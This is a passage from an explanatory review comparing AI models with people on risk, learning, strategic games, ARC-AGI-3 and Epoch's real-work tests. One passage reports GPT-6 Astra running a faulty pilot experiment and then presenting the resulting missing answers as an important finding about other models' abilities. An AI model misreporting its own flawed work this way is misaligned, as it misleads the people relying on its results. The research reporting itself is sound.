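The strength of their preferences was less stable. Moving an investment to another position on the list could change its score. So could adding a third investment worse than the other two, even though this should make no difference. These shifts rarely matter when one option is clearly better, but they can decide a close choice.

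Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to have a level of risk aversion they chose in advance, and its choices closely matched that level. Developers can therefore change a default like this one. The models they measured answered without reasoning first, so an agent that works through the figures might treat the same investments differently.

### Following the last outcome

Reading a list of past payoffs is still different from making choices and seeing the result of each one. Horowitz and Plonsky had 110 people and agents built on two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between two options 100 times without being told the odds. After each choice, the player saw the payoffs from both options.

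In two of the tasks, one option always paid nothing and the other was a gamble with a rare, large outcome. The ranges in the table cover two ways of supplying the history, either as an ongoing conversation or as a complete record that the harness repeated before every choice.

| Measure | People | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble that usually pays 1 and rarely loses 10 | 71% | 74–85% | 82–90% |
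| Chose the gamble that usually loses 1 and rarely pays 10 | 28% | 14–16% | 33–49% |
| Choices that matched the better option in the last round, averaged over four tasks | 67% | 84–91% | 78–82% |

On average, the models' choices resembled people's. Both usually chose the option with the lower average payoff, as if they gave the rare event too little weight. Recalling prospect theory can't explain the models' choices, because that theory predicts too much weight on rare events.

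The order of their choices differed greatly. Horowitz and Plonsky compared each player with three simple strategies. One picks whichever option did better in the last round, another picks the option with the higher average so far, and the third stays with an option after a gain and switches otherwise. The models' choices fitted the last-round rule best overall. That rule alone leads to underweighting rare events, because in 90% of rounds a gamble that usually pays 1 does better than an option that pays nothing.

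After a rare event, the models reacted strongly in the next round and had almost returned to normal one round later. People, unlike the models, were least responsive to the event three rounds after it happened and then became more responsive again. People also tended to switch after any surprise, even to an option that had just done badly, while the models did not. People who had avoided the first gamble moved to it 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10, compared with 48% after seeing it pay 1.

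In most tasks, the agents kept following the last outcome even when the harness gave them the complete record, from which they could have worked out the averages. The exception was a task where one option never did worse than the other, and Gemini chose the better option 96% of the time when it had the complete record. These were inexpensive models from 2024. The histories in Ge and colleagues' experiment had little effect on the newer GPT-5.1, but it made only a single choice from a finished record. Neither study tested a reasoning model over 100 rounds of its own choices.

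### Collecting evidence and drawing conclusions

Players in that experiment saw the result of both options whatever they chose. More often, a decision-maker has to choose what information to gather before interpreting it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured these two skills separately. In its task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then identifies the one that usually shows red. The presses earn nothing and only provide evidence for that final answer.

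Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the unusual one. If button A shows red, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives a new chance of:

(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 37.5%

A green result would lower it to about 6%. The best strategy in this game is to always press the available button with the highest probability and name the most probable one at the end. It succeeds 67.8% of the time.

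To find where players fell short, the researchers calculated how often each player would have been right by drawing the best possible conclusion from the evidence they had collected. The loss from sampling is the gap between that figure and 67.8%, and the loss from inference is the gap between that figure and the player's actual success rate.

| Player | Lost through sampling | Lost through inference |
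|---|---|---|
| 46 people, 100 games each | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Eight reasoning models at high effort, on average | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

The total losses are similar, at 7.3 and 8.0 points, but they come from different stages. People collected evidence almost perfectly but made mistakes using it. The reasoning models used their evidence well but collected worse evidence. Every language model lost more through sampling than people did, and chance could explain the difference for only one of them.

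More reasoning improved the models' final answers more than their choice of which buttons to press. Raising reasoning effort from low to high reduced the eight models' inference loss by 10.9 points and their sampling loss by 3.0. At low effort, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost without regard to the evidence, and after 15 rounds the button it named had a 52% chance of being right, compared with 80% at high effort. The small gain in sampling doesn't seem to come from too little reasoning about which button to press, since the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote more reasoning before choosing a button to press than before giving its final answer.

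The comparison was not perfectly equal because the screen prevented people from pressing an unavailable button, while the models could name one and waste the round. But reasoning still improved inference more than sampling when the researchers removed games with such errors. The researchers used only one set of odds and explained the rules in the instructions, so the results may not extend to games that players have to work out for themselves.

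Guiomar and colleagues also tested versions of Centaur, which performed near chance and no better than comparable Llama models. Training on human choices had not taught them to collect evidence as well as people do. The reasoning models' weakness matters more in practice, because agents increasingly choose their own searches and tests, and better reasoning afterward can't make up for missing evidence.

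## Decisions that depend on other players

The buttons in the last experiment showed red at fixed rates, whatever the player did. In a market or a negotiation, the best choice depends on what other people or agents do, so a player has to predict their actions.

Other players also make it harder to say what is rational. The usual benchmark is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own. But an equilibrium choice is the best one only if the other players make theirs too, and people often don't. Models tend to choose closer to the equilibrium than people do in guessing games and simulated trading, although that does not always help them win. When models bargain or work in pairs, they differ from people in many ways that are no more rational.

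### Guessing two thirds of the average

Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33, which takes one step of reasoning. A player who expects the others to take that step guesses 22, and further steps lead to 15, 10 and 7. After k steps the guess is 50 × (2/3)^k, which shrinks towards 0, the equilibrium. A guess is therefore a clue to how many steps a player expects the others to take.

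In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave the game to five models from 2024 and 2025. They recreated 16 versions of the game from five human studies published between 1995 and 2023, and collected 50 answers from each model for each version. The table shows the average guesses in three of these versions.

| Player | 18 players, students | Two players, economics students | Two players, conference audience |
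|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.7 | 35.6 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.6 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 26.0 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 22.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 18.7 | 0.9 |

The models guessed lower than people in nearly every comparison. Alekseenko and colleagues call this more sophisticated play, but a lower guess is not always a better one. The students in the first column averaged 36.7, so the winning number was about 24. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would have come close to it. Llama 4 Maverick, which was nearest to the equilibrium, would have missed by more than 20, a bigger miss than the students' average.

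All five models guessed lower when the prompt described stronger opponents. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 0.4 on average against people with high scores on a test of reflective thinking, and 24.9 against people with low scores. Human groups differ in the same direction. But the prompt also told each model that it belonged to its opponents' group and had the same skills and knowledge, so the model may have been adjusting to its opponents or playing the part of one of them. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) ran 4,200 trials that described the opponents as humans, other AI models or AI models like the player, and concluded that the models treat themselves as more rational than people.

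The two-player version has a simple solution. If the guesses are x and y, the target is (x + y)/3, which is below their midpoint, (x + y)/2. The lower guess is therefore always closer, so 0 can never lose. None of the models' 500 explanations for this version included that argument. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, quotes the researchers as surprised that even the most advanced models missed it. In missing it, the models departed from the rational benchmark, much like most people. In the original study, only 10% of students and 37% of the conference audience chose 0.

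In the 18-player game with students, guesses varied widely with size among Llama models. The average guess was 53 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 39 for one with 3 billion, and 18 for one with 405 billion. Of the models that guessed above the human average, the 3-billion-parameter model came closest to it. But a player who picks numbers at random also averages 50, so a guess in that region is weak evidence of human-like reasoning.

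People may also misjudge the models they play against. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants played a three-person version for money against ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Claude 2. Both models guessed 50, which takes no steps of reasoning.

### Following the herd in a market

Players in the guessing game choose at the same time, but investors can watch each other trade, and a trade reveals something about what the trader knows. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing, and its price is fixed at $50. Investors trade in turn, and each gets a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time.

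The first two investors get good signals and buy. The third gets a bad signal but can infer the two good ones from the purchases. One good signal cancels the bad one, which leaves a 70% chance that the asset is worth $100, so the third investor also buys. The third investor would have bought with either signal, so the fourth learns nothing from that purchase, and everyone from then on buys regardless of their own signal. Economists call this an information cascade. If the asset is worthless, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two signals are both wrong and start a cascade of buying.

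A price that responds to trades weakens this effect. If the price reflected what the first two purchases revealed, it would be about $84. The third investor, who values the asset at $70, should then follow the bad signal and sell.

Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 trading experiment of this kind with AI agents in place of its 32 finance professionals. Their Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, counts a decision as rational if the trader based it on their private information.

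| Measure | AI agents | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Rational decisions | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions in a cascade | 0–9% | about 20% |

The ranges cover different versions of the experiment. The agents also made none of the outright trading errors the professionals made. When the agents did set their own signal aside, they traded against the market's direction.

By this measure the agents were clearly more rational, but it overstates their advantage. Past trades contain other investors' information, and using it is sometimes more profitable than relying on one's own signal. Hansen and Lee found that the agents neglected this information and occasionally made worse choices as a result. After the researchers added guidance on maximising profit, which the professionals had not received, the agents joined cascades when doing so was profitable, though they still tended to avoid herding.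 Part of their advantage therefore came from strongly favouring their own signal in a setting where that was usually right.

Changing the colours of the signals also affected the agents' decisions, although colour is irrelevant under the stated rules. The original experiment used neutral colours. Using green for good news and red for bad made little difference, but when red meant that the asset was probably valuable, the agents made very few rational decisions. Hansen and Lee take this as a sign of conditioning inherited from humans, but no people traded with the reversed colours.

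The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, and the results are averages over the four. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Fewer cascades might not make markets calmer, because many investors who use the same model could make the same trade in response to the same news without observing each other. Hansen and Lee treat this as a separate risk, and their experiment does not measure it.

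### Dividing a sum of money

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive amount, so in equilibrium the proposer offers almost nothing. Among people, the average offer is a little over 40% of the sum, the most common offer is half, and responders often reject offers below 20%.

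*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six models with sums from $10 to $10,000. The models either played for themselves or advised a person, and the other player was either a human or an AI. The table's third column shows how many percentage points the offer changed when the responder was human.

| Model | Average offer | Change for a human responder | Lowest share it would accept |
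|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 7.5% | +7 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 23% | −24 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version (2025) | 33% | +27 | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 44% | no clear change | 10% |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 62% | +7 | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 68% | +13 | 36% |

GPT-5 mini played closest to the equilibrium in both roles. This strategy works against a responder who accepts any offer, but not against people who reject offers they find insulting. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that when GPT-5 mini played for itself, it gave up about 60% of the payoff it could have earned from people, assuming they accept offers of 25% or more, compared with about 8% against an AI responder.

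Llama 3.3's human-looking average offer of 44% combines two policies too different to come from a single human-like sense of fairness. Its estimated offer was about 92% when it played for itself against another AI for $10, compared with about 20% when it advised a person.

Offers above half are the hardest to explain. Mistral, advising a person with $10 to divide, recommended keeping $1 and giving the AI responder $9 to make acceptance more likely. Many of the models' explanations gave the same reason, and in a revised version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the seemingly altruistic offers reflect the risk of rejection. But such an offer makes little sense as a hedge, because offering $9 instead of $5 costs the proposer $4 and barely reduces that risk. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training models to be helpful and polite may be responsible, but they did not compare models before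 and after that training. They also warn that a model's written reasons do not establish how it arrived at an offer.

Most of the models offered more to humans than to AIs, which can be sensible because people reject low offers and an AI may not. But Gemma offered more to AIs, and people show no general tendency to offer more to either. In *Ultimatum bargaining*, Ozkes and Hanaki (2024) found that participants mostly treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, though they gave up more money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

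Comparing offers in the ultimatum and dictator games shows whether a proposer takes rejection into account. In the dictator game, the other player has to accept any offer. People typically offer more in the ultimatum game, partly because the other player could reject a low offer and leave the proposer with nothing. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, asked ten models for offers in both games, 150 times in each condition.

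Only five of the ten models generally offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player could reject the offer, than in the dictator game, where they couldn't: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1. The other five, including GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game, which neither self-interest nor fairness explains. At the opposite extreme, DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing in the dictator game. Its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, though it also made more generous offers, and its written reasoning was about how little it could offer without being refused. It was the only model that wrote out its reasoning before answering, so some of the others might do better if they could reason first.

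Polachek and colleagues compared ten models with people in an experiment in northeast India, where stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest stake was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. People offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Only one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did so consistently, and its offers were far lower than people's. Most models also offered less when the prompt gave them money beforehand, though this had no significant effect on people's offers.

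Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with five consumer chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. All five offered between 30% and 47% on average, which is within the human range, so the very low and very high offers in the earlier study are not typical of all models. The chatbots' offers rose by 4 to 25 points when the responder was human. Gu argues that training on human feedback has led models to behave as if they were human. The averages alone don't support that conclusion, as Llama 3.3's 44% shows. A proposer who simply knows that people reject low offers would also offer more to a human.

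### Foraging with a partner

In the games so far, each player makes a single decision or takes a turn in a queue. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) follows two players through 60 joint decisions. Agents built on Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, did a task that 764 people had already done.

The player chooses one of nine locations on a line with a predator at the far end. Location L earns L² points, from 1 to 81, but the risk of an attack rises closer to the predator. A player who is attacked loses 10 points. Players have to learn the risk from experience. They play 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a partner. In the joint rounds, each privately picks a location, and both end up at the midpoint between their choices.

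To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers fitted a cognitive model that values a location at:

V × r^θ − (1 − V) × 10^θ

V is the learned chance of escaping attack, r is the reward, and θ is the risk preference. A player with a θ of 1 cares only about average points, and a player with a lower θ is more cautious. Suppose location 5 is safe 60% of the time and gives 25 points, location 7 is safe 40% of the time and gives 49 points, and an attack at either location loses the player 10 points. Location 5 then averages 11 points and location 7 averages 13.6, so a player with a θ of 1 picks location 7. With a θ of 0.65, location 5 has a value of about 3.1 and location 7 about 2.3, so the player picks location 5.

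| Playing alone | 100 agents | 764 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average θ | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation of θ | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Average location | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Standard deviation of location | 0.70 | 1.36 |

The average agent was slightly more cautious than the average person, but well within the human range. The agents differed more from people in how much they varied. The spread among a hundred copies of one model was little more than half as wide as among people, with far fewer bold or timid players.

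The copies were too alike for a study of compromise, so Okada and colleagues gave 800 further agents short descriptions of their attitude to risk. The descriptions had large and sometimes odd effects. Agents told to "lean toward the safer option" stayed at location 1 in every round. Agents told that the best choice has the highest average payoff, and that they should weigh gains and losses evenly, should have had a θ near 1, but theirs was 0.33, so the researchers used them as the cautious group.

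In pairs of agents with different attitudes, the partners moved towards each other, as people do. On average, bold people moved further towards their partner than cautious people did (0.54 locations against 0.34), but cautious agents moved further than bold ones (0.67 against 0.36). Both people and agents earned more points in pairs than alone, and the agents' gain was larger.

People and agents differed more in how they moved from round to round. The researchers estimated how a player's next move depended on the distance from their partner and on the partner's last move. A person who was three locations beyond their partner tended to move back by about 1.1 locations, and an agent by about 0.2. People also tended to move back a little after their partner moved forward, while agents showed no detectable response to their partner's last move. The agents ended up closer together, as people did,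 but without the same give and take.

This difference does not make the agents more rational. They gained more, but many started from extreme positions that the researchers had assigned, so they had more to gain from meeting a partner in the middle. In the fitted model, the average agent gave its partner's preference a weight of 0.21, compared with 0.34 for people, and 42% of agents gave it no weight or a negative one.

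After each round, the players also divided the credit or blame. People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though those who gave their partner more weight showed less of this bias. The agents had a weaker version of the bias and split responsibility equally in 74% of rounds. Once the researchers allowed for the distance between partners, the agents' bias had no significant connection with how much weight they gave their partner, so their answers about responsibility were a poor guide to whether they would adjust.

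The agents may have been rigid partly because every prompt repeated their assigned attitudes, while no one reminded the people to be bold or cautious. The agents also answered without writing any reasoning first. A test that let several current models reason before answering, and paired them with people as well as with each other, would show how much of the missing reciprocity is due to this model and this set-up.

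## How well agents learn unfamiliar games compared with people

In the experiments described so far, researchers told the players what they could do and what counted as success. People often have to work this out for themselves, for example when they use an unfamiliar device, and so do agents operating software they have never seen. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how efficiently players do this in 135 small video games without instructions. The foundation wants to measure how far AI still is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

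### Games without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action per turn. Depending on the game, an action can be one of five keys, an undo or a click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The prompt for AI models contains little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The player has to build a world model, an account of which objects matter, how each action changes the game and what completes a level. The first level is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

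The designers wanted to test reasoning rather than knowledge, so they left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and collide, and that some objects pursue goals.

The designers also tried to prevent contamination, where a model has seen test material during training. They believe this affected the foundation's two earlier sets of puzzles, which use numbers to stand for colours. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on those puzzles, the model's reasoning matched the numbers 3 and 6 to the right colours, although the prompt had not said which colours they stood for. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 games and withheld the other 110, whose rules are mostly different from those of the published games.

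A model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the solutions. Its developer could still have trained it on many similar games, and the foundation describes how this might work. The model would invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that succeeded. People don't start from nothing either, since many have played other video games.

### Counting actions

The benchmark measures action efficiency, or how few actions a player needs to complete a new task, compared with people. The score for a level is:

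(human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If people need 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 4%, and the foundation stops it there, because agents may use at most five times as many actions as people. Because the ratio is squared, an agent that tries everything until something works gets a low score.

Later levels count more toward the score. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. An agent that plays the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. An agent that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores only 25%. A middling score can therefore mean either that an agent learns slowly or that it fails to learn some of the rules.

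Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can reason for as long as its settings allow before each move, so the score measures how much experience of the game it needed, not how much computing it used.

### What counts as human performance

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person played a series of games for 90 minutes and earned $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard.

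Individual people did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the unpublished ones. Of those attempts, 145 (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

At launch, the human baseline for each level was the number of actions the second-best player took. The foundation found that scores could depend on luck under this standard, because in at least one level an early choice made without enough information could make the lowest count impossible to achieve. By April 2026, it had switched to the median player's count and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%. It estimated that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage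 point.

The median covers only people who completed the level, so a score of 100% is well above what a typical participant achieved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%. People also earned the bonus for solving games, however many actions they took, so some might have been able to use fewer.

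### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark came out in March, no frontier model reached 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. The table gives scores from the following months. Its last column shows results from a harness that preserves a model's private reasoning from one turn to the next.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
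|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | no figure |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no comparable figure |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | no figure |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no figure |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also compares the model's play with people's. In a run at maximum reasoning effort, with its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 98.6%. It used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. The 99.9% figure comes from a separate run at a lower effort setting. Measured against the second-best player, which was the original standard, Astra would have used fewer actions on at most 96% of levels.

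Astra used fewer actions than people but was more expensive. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation announced on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%. The foundation also runs a competition for open-source systems that work without an internet connection. The company Tufa Labs won that competition with 72.56%, but no one has yet won its $700,000 grand prize.

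### Why preserved reasoning makes such a difference

The standard harness sends a model the recent frames, its past moves and its visible replies, but discards the model's private reasoning before each move. The version that OpenAI examined in July also deleted the oldest material once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 frames, while people take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game.

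OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning throughout a task, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both settings on, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says that without them, the model had been working out each game again on every turn, because it could see its earlier moves but not the plans behind them. The 38.3% is not comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, because the public games are easier.

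Astra's results support the same conclusion. The foundation's second harness, the "provider adapter", lets each model use the memory features its developer designed for it. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. In the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. Reasoning more on each turn seems to have made up for some of the lost memory, but not all.

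In the standard harness, Astra did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at low effort (17.5%). This may be because, with reasoning off, the model works more things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. The foundation did not test this explanation.

### Whether the higher score belongs to the model

At launch, the foundation argued that official scores should come from models without special help, because people take the test with no advice on how to play and a harness can contain much of its designer's intelligence. A harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that success with such a harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games. It also wanted every model to use the same interface, so that differences in score would reflect the models.

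OpenAI replied that a common interface is not neutral if it removes something a model was trained to rely on. Its models are trained to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and customers use them that way. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a further complaint, that ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's model through an older interface without features that Anthropic's already had. If so, the test settings account for part of the gap between the two July scores.

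Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, accepted much of OpenAI's case. In statements that The Decoder quotes, he rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every customer. He concedes that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. The foundation now publishes both scores.

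The higher score is the better one to compare with people's scores. People remember what they were thinking on the previous move, so an agent that loses its reasoning every turn is at a disadvantage. The adapter also supplies no strategies for the games, so Astra had to learn their rules by playing. However, the score measures the model and its memory system together. A company that runs the same model in a harness that discards reasoning should expect results closer to the lower score.

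An agent's results are harder to compare with people's when its harness lets it write and run code, because the human testers had no code and no scratch pad. The foundation also tried Astra in one such harness, PRO-LONG, where the model wrote a small set of programs for each game, including some that searched for moves and one that checked its predictions against what happened.

An agent can also keep lasting memory in ordinary files instead of hidden reasoning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that did this. The agent tested ideas about a game with short series of actions, then recorded the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and any reusable scripts. It ran on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder compressed to fit on a single graphics card, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.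 Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one. Because he built the system for this competition, its score is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's.

### Predictions that failed

Before the launch, the foundation expected action efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and AI, because even an AI that could finish a game would need much more exploration than a person. This was true of the programs that led an early trial of the benchmark in 2025. The winner trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, tried as many of those actions as it could, and scored 12.58%. Astra, however, does not need much more exploration than a person. The foundation now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a frontier model that has learned how a game works generally plays it about as efficiently as people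 do.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation also made the broader claim that models reason well only in fields their training covers and where they can check answers exactly, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. Astra's near-perfect score on unpublished games with unfamiliar rules counts against this claim, unless its training included a great many similar games. ARC Prize still described the games as easy for humans and hard for AI in the summer, when it awarded a prize for the best open-source entries up to 30 June, but that contrast had gone by September.

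The foundation has said from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. It says the games are too limited in scope to represent the complexity of the real world.

### What closed games leave out

The games are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player who presses a key once and sees a block move can rely on that result. A single press revealed much less in the button experiment by Guiomar and colleagues, where reasoning models collected worse evidence than people. Astra's low action counts show that it explores efficiently when one observation can answer a question, but they do not show that newer models now collect evidence as well as people do when results are noisy.

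Agents can still do well at games that involve chance, though. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game with random elements, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Like the ARC games, Slay the Spire has fixed rules and a clear way to win.

Most office work has neither. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested agents on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could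 hand over the work. The researchers count 65% as a failure because a manager would reject or send back every one of those tasks.

Astra's mistakes are informative because the same model had almost completed ARC-AGI-3. In one task, it ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In a game, a wrong idea about the rules soon leads to a move that doesn't work. This experiment ran to the end and produced numbers. Nothing in the task showed that the set-up was faulty, but a careful researcher would have asked why so many answers were missing.

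Other failures came from poor judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but made a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple one. Agents did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

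Newer models have not closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks in November. None met the employee standard, including GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

The two tests also compare agents with different groups of people. The game players were members of the public seeing each game for the first time, while Epoch's standard is the work of employees who know the organisation and its readers. A newcomer to Epoch might fail some of the same tasks, so the results do not show that people in general still do this work better than agents. However, an employer deciding whether to give a job to an agent would compare the agent with the staff who do that job now.

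## How people and agents explore unfamiliar games

An action count shows how much experience a player needed to learn a game, but not how the player used that experience. Someone who pushes the same block five times may be testing an idea, carrying out a plan or repeating a mistake. Two studies, from October and November 2026, tried to tell these apart in the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without stated rules or goals. One recorded people talking as they played, and the other followed people and a model move by move through a single game.

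### Thinking aloud while playing

For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recruited players online and recorded their voices and moves. Participants first had to finish a practice game within ten minutes. They then received up to three of the 25 public games, with an hour for each. The researchers told them that detailed commentary mattered more than speed, and a reminder appeared after about ten seconds of silence. The analysis covered 144 plays by 64 people, all ending in a complete solution.

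For comparison, they collected 250 published plays of the same games by agents, from ten set-ups that each played every game once. Four of the set-ups used simple harnesses, and six gave the model more memory or tools. One of the richer harnesses, *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), stores every image of the game so that the model can look at any of them again. Another, Schema, has the model write the game's rules as a program and test it against what happened (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Most of the comparisons with people use 119 successful plays from VISTA, Schema and a third harness, OPINE-World, all running Claude or GPT models from 2026.

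### Dating the moment a player recognised a rule

Liu and colleagues broke the games down into 354 rules, such as "clicking a green support removes it". For each play, they looked for the first action on which a rule took effect (the trigger) and the first action by which the player's words or behaviour showed a correct understanding of it (recognition). Code they inserted into the games detected triggers automatically. Recognition required either a correct statement of the rule or a deliberate move whose outcome ruled out other explanations. Setting off a rule by accident or finishing the level did not count.

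On average, people recognised a rule 91 actions after triggering it, and agents with richer harnesses 24 actions after. People recognised 4% of rules before triggering them, and agents in the three richer harnesses recognised 7% to 11%. In a maze game, for example, one participant identified the green endpoint as the goal before action 14 and reached it on action 23.

That gap probably exaggerates how much faster the agents understood the rules. Recognition is dated from when evidence of understanding appears, which depends on how much a player says or writes. An agent in VISTA predicts the result of each move before making it, so a rule soon appears in its record. A person can understand a rule for some time before mentioning it. The agents' records can also contain too little to show what they understood. GPT-6 Astra completed all 25 games when its harness preserved its private reasoning,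 but the researchers found evidence that it recognised only 41% of the rules. In the standard harness, where it completed 12 games, the figure was 78%.

### Similarities and differences

| Measure | People (144 plays) | Agents (119 plays) |
|---|---|---|
| Plays with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Wrong conclusions about a rule, later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |
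| Failed attempts at a goal, followed by recovery | 916 of 1,002 | 728 of 822 |
| Information-seeking actions that tested a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Information-seeking actions without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
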